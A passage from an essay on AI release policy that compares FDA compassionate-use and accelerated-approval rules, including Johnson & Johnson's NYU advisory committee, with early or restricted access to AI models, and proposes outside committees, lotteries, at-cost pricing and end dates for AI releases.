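These figures apply trial results to patients outside trials, who are often frailer, so the true gain may be smaller. Some drugs may also ease symptoms without lengthening life, but a measure that includes quality of life gives a similar result. The ASCO Post's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Demonstrated Benefit Within 5 Years* reports that 43% of cancer drugs given accelerated approval had shown a benefit in either survival or quality of life within five years. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that, of the drug uses in the same study with at least five years of follow-up, the FDA or the companies had withdrawn 22%, and 15% were still in trials after a median of 6.3 years.

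Part of the problem is that bad drugs stay in the early period longer than good ones. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that drugs whose confirmatory trials showed longer survival won full approval after a median of 2.2 years, and the others after 3.7. Early access therefore gives patients less extra time with the best drugs than with the doubtful ones. When Naci and colleagues limited the early period in their model to 17 months, the cost per year of life gained fell by about a third, to $179,000, because the limit reduced spending by a larger share than it reduced the benefit.

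Charging full price makes the delay worse, because a company that already sells a drug has less to gain from a trial that might take it off the market. The limit on what companies can charge for compassionate use is meant to remove this incentive.

### An outside committee for Johnson & Johnson

Since companies refuse more requests than the FDA does, fairness depends largely on how companies decide which requests to grant. In May 2015 Johnson & Johnson asked ethicists at New York University for help, and the ethicists formed the Compassionate Use Advisory Committee, according to NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics Compassionate Use Advisory Committee*. Caplan became its chair, and its members are doctors, bioethicists and patient representatives from outside the company.

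The committee began with a cancer drug in very short supply. Doctors described their patients on a standard form, and the organizers aimed to remove names so that patients at famous hospitals or with large online followings had no advantage. BMJ's *A Novel Approach to Compassionate Use Allocation* (2018) explains why the members didn't use simpler methods. First come, first served favors patients whose doctors hear about new drugs early, and a lottery ignores who is sickest and who is most likely to benefit.

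The committee only advises, and Johnson & Johnson makes the final decision. Caplan chairs it without pay, but the company pays the university to run it. People involved in the committee have also written much of what is known about it, including *A Pioneering Industry-Academia Collaboration Celebrates 10 Years*, a ten-year review by MacCracken, Kearns and Caplan. Even so, the committee separates the decision about who should get a drug from the decision about how much the company can spare, which a company would otherwise make together. The company's commercial interests have much less influence on who gets the drug once outsiders handle that decision.

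### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most important difference is consent, which Bostrom's comparison with surgery also left out. A patient who takes an unproven drug bears most of the risk herself, but criminals could use a newly released AI model to attack a hospital that has never used it.

The dying patient in the earlier example gained 5.1 months on average. Suppose her treatment also exposed 1,000 strangers to a 1% chance of losing three months each. Together they would lose 30 months on average, about six times what she gains. Her consent can't settle whether they should bear that risk, and her desperation doesn't make the treatment any safer for them. She also can't lose more than the few months she has left, while the harm from a released model has no such limit.

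Early access to a medicine can also harm people other than the patient who takes it. The women who had marrow transplants outside trials unintentionally harmed later patients, and the fourth condition for compassionate use is meant to protect such patients. The FDA can do this by protecting the trials, but nothing comparable protects everyone a misused AI model might harm.

Daniel Carpenter, who led the study of FDA deadlines, and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that drug-style approval fits the most advanced AI models poorly if regulators simply copy it. Unlike a drug, which is a fixed product, an AI model is hard to define because developers keep adapting it. Its possible harms are also much less well understood and can spread from one person to another. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, was more optimistic in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommended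 requiring AI companies to show regulators that their models are safe enough before release, as drug companies do. Both works are about ordinary approval, not access for people in urgent need.

Critics usually accuse drug companies of withholding unapproved products from desperate people, and AI companies of releasing theirs too soon. When a drug company says a patient needs an unapproved drug, it has no obvious reason to exaggerate, because it earns little from compassionate use and risks bad publicity. An AI company's claim that people need its product is weaker evidence, because the company earns money from an early release and may overtake a rival.

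The comparison with unproven medicines works best when the people who get early access also bear most of the risk, as blind users did with Be My Eyes. It works worst for open weights, because nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded, whereas a doctor can stop giving a drug.

### Rules that could carry over

Several of the medical rules would still be useful for AI, because they test the benefit and don't depend on who bears the risk.

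A request for compassionate use is made for a specific patient. The FDA also has separate procedures for mid-sized groups and for wide use, and it asks for more evidence as the group grows. The need of a few patients never allows a company to sell the drug to everyone else. An AI company that cites an urgent need could likewise say who has that need and how many people that is, and offer more evidence of safety before each expansion.

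The rule about alternatives would have to be checked more often for AI, because a model may have an equally good rival within weeks, while a new drug may be the only treatment for years. Each month, a company could compare its model with the best available product on the exact task it calls urgent. Once a rival's model did that task equally well, the urgent need would no longer justify special access.

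Testing should also continue during early access, with a fixed end date, so that doubtful products don't linger as some cancer drugs did. AI companies could also borrow the lottery from medicine. Anthropic could not give Mythos to every organization that might need it. To measure the benefit of early access directly, it could have ranked applicants by need, drawn lots among those with equal claims, and compared how many flaws the winners and losers repaired over the next two months. The losers would have been no worse off than the organizations it actually turned away.

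Selling at cost would be easy to define. The company would charge early users for the computing power they use, but not for training the model. This would be a weaker safeguard than in medicine, because an AI company in a race may willingly sell at cost, or even at a loss, to win customers before a rival does. The FDA's other limits would help. Its permission to charge expires and covers only the patients it has authorized. An AI company that accepted a low price, a limited number of users and an end date would gain little market share from early access, so its claim that people needed the model would be more convincing.

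The last rule is that someone outside the company should judge the claim. Embedded evaluators already examine the risks of some models, but nobody outside the companies decides whether a need is urgent or who should get access first. A committee like the one in New York could do this for a restricted cybersecurity model. Hiding applicants' names would be harder, because the importance of repairing a program depends on who uses it. The members would also need to keep the flaws secret. The company could keep the final decision, as Johnson & Johnson does, if it published how often it overruled the committee.
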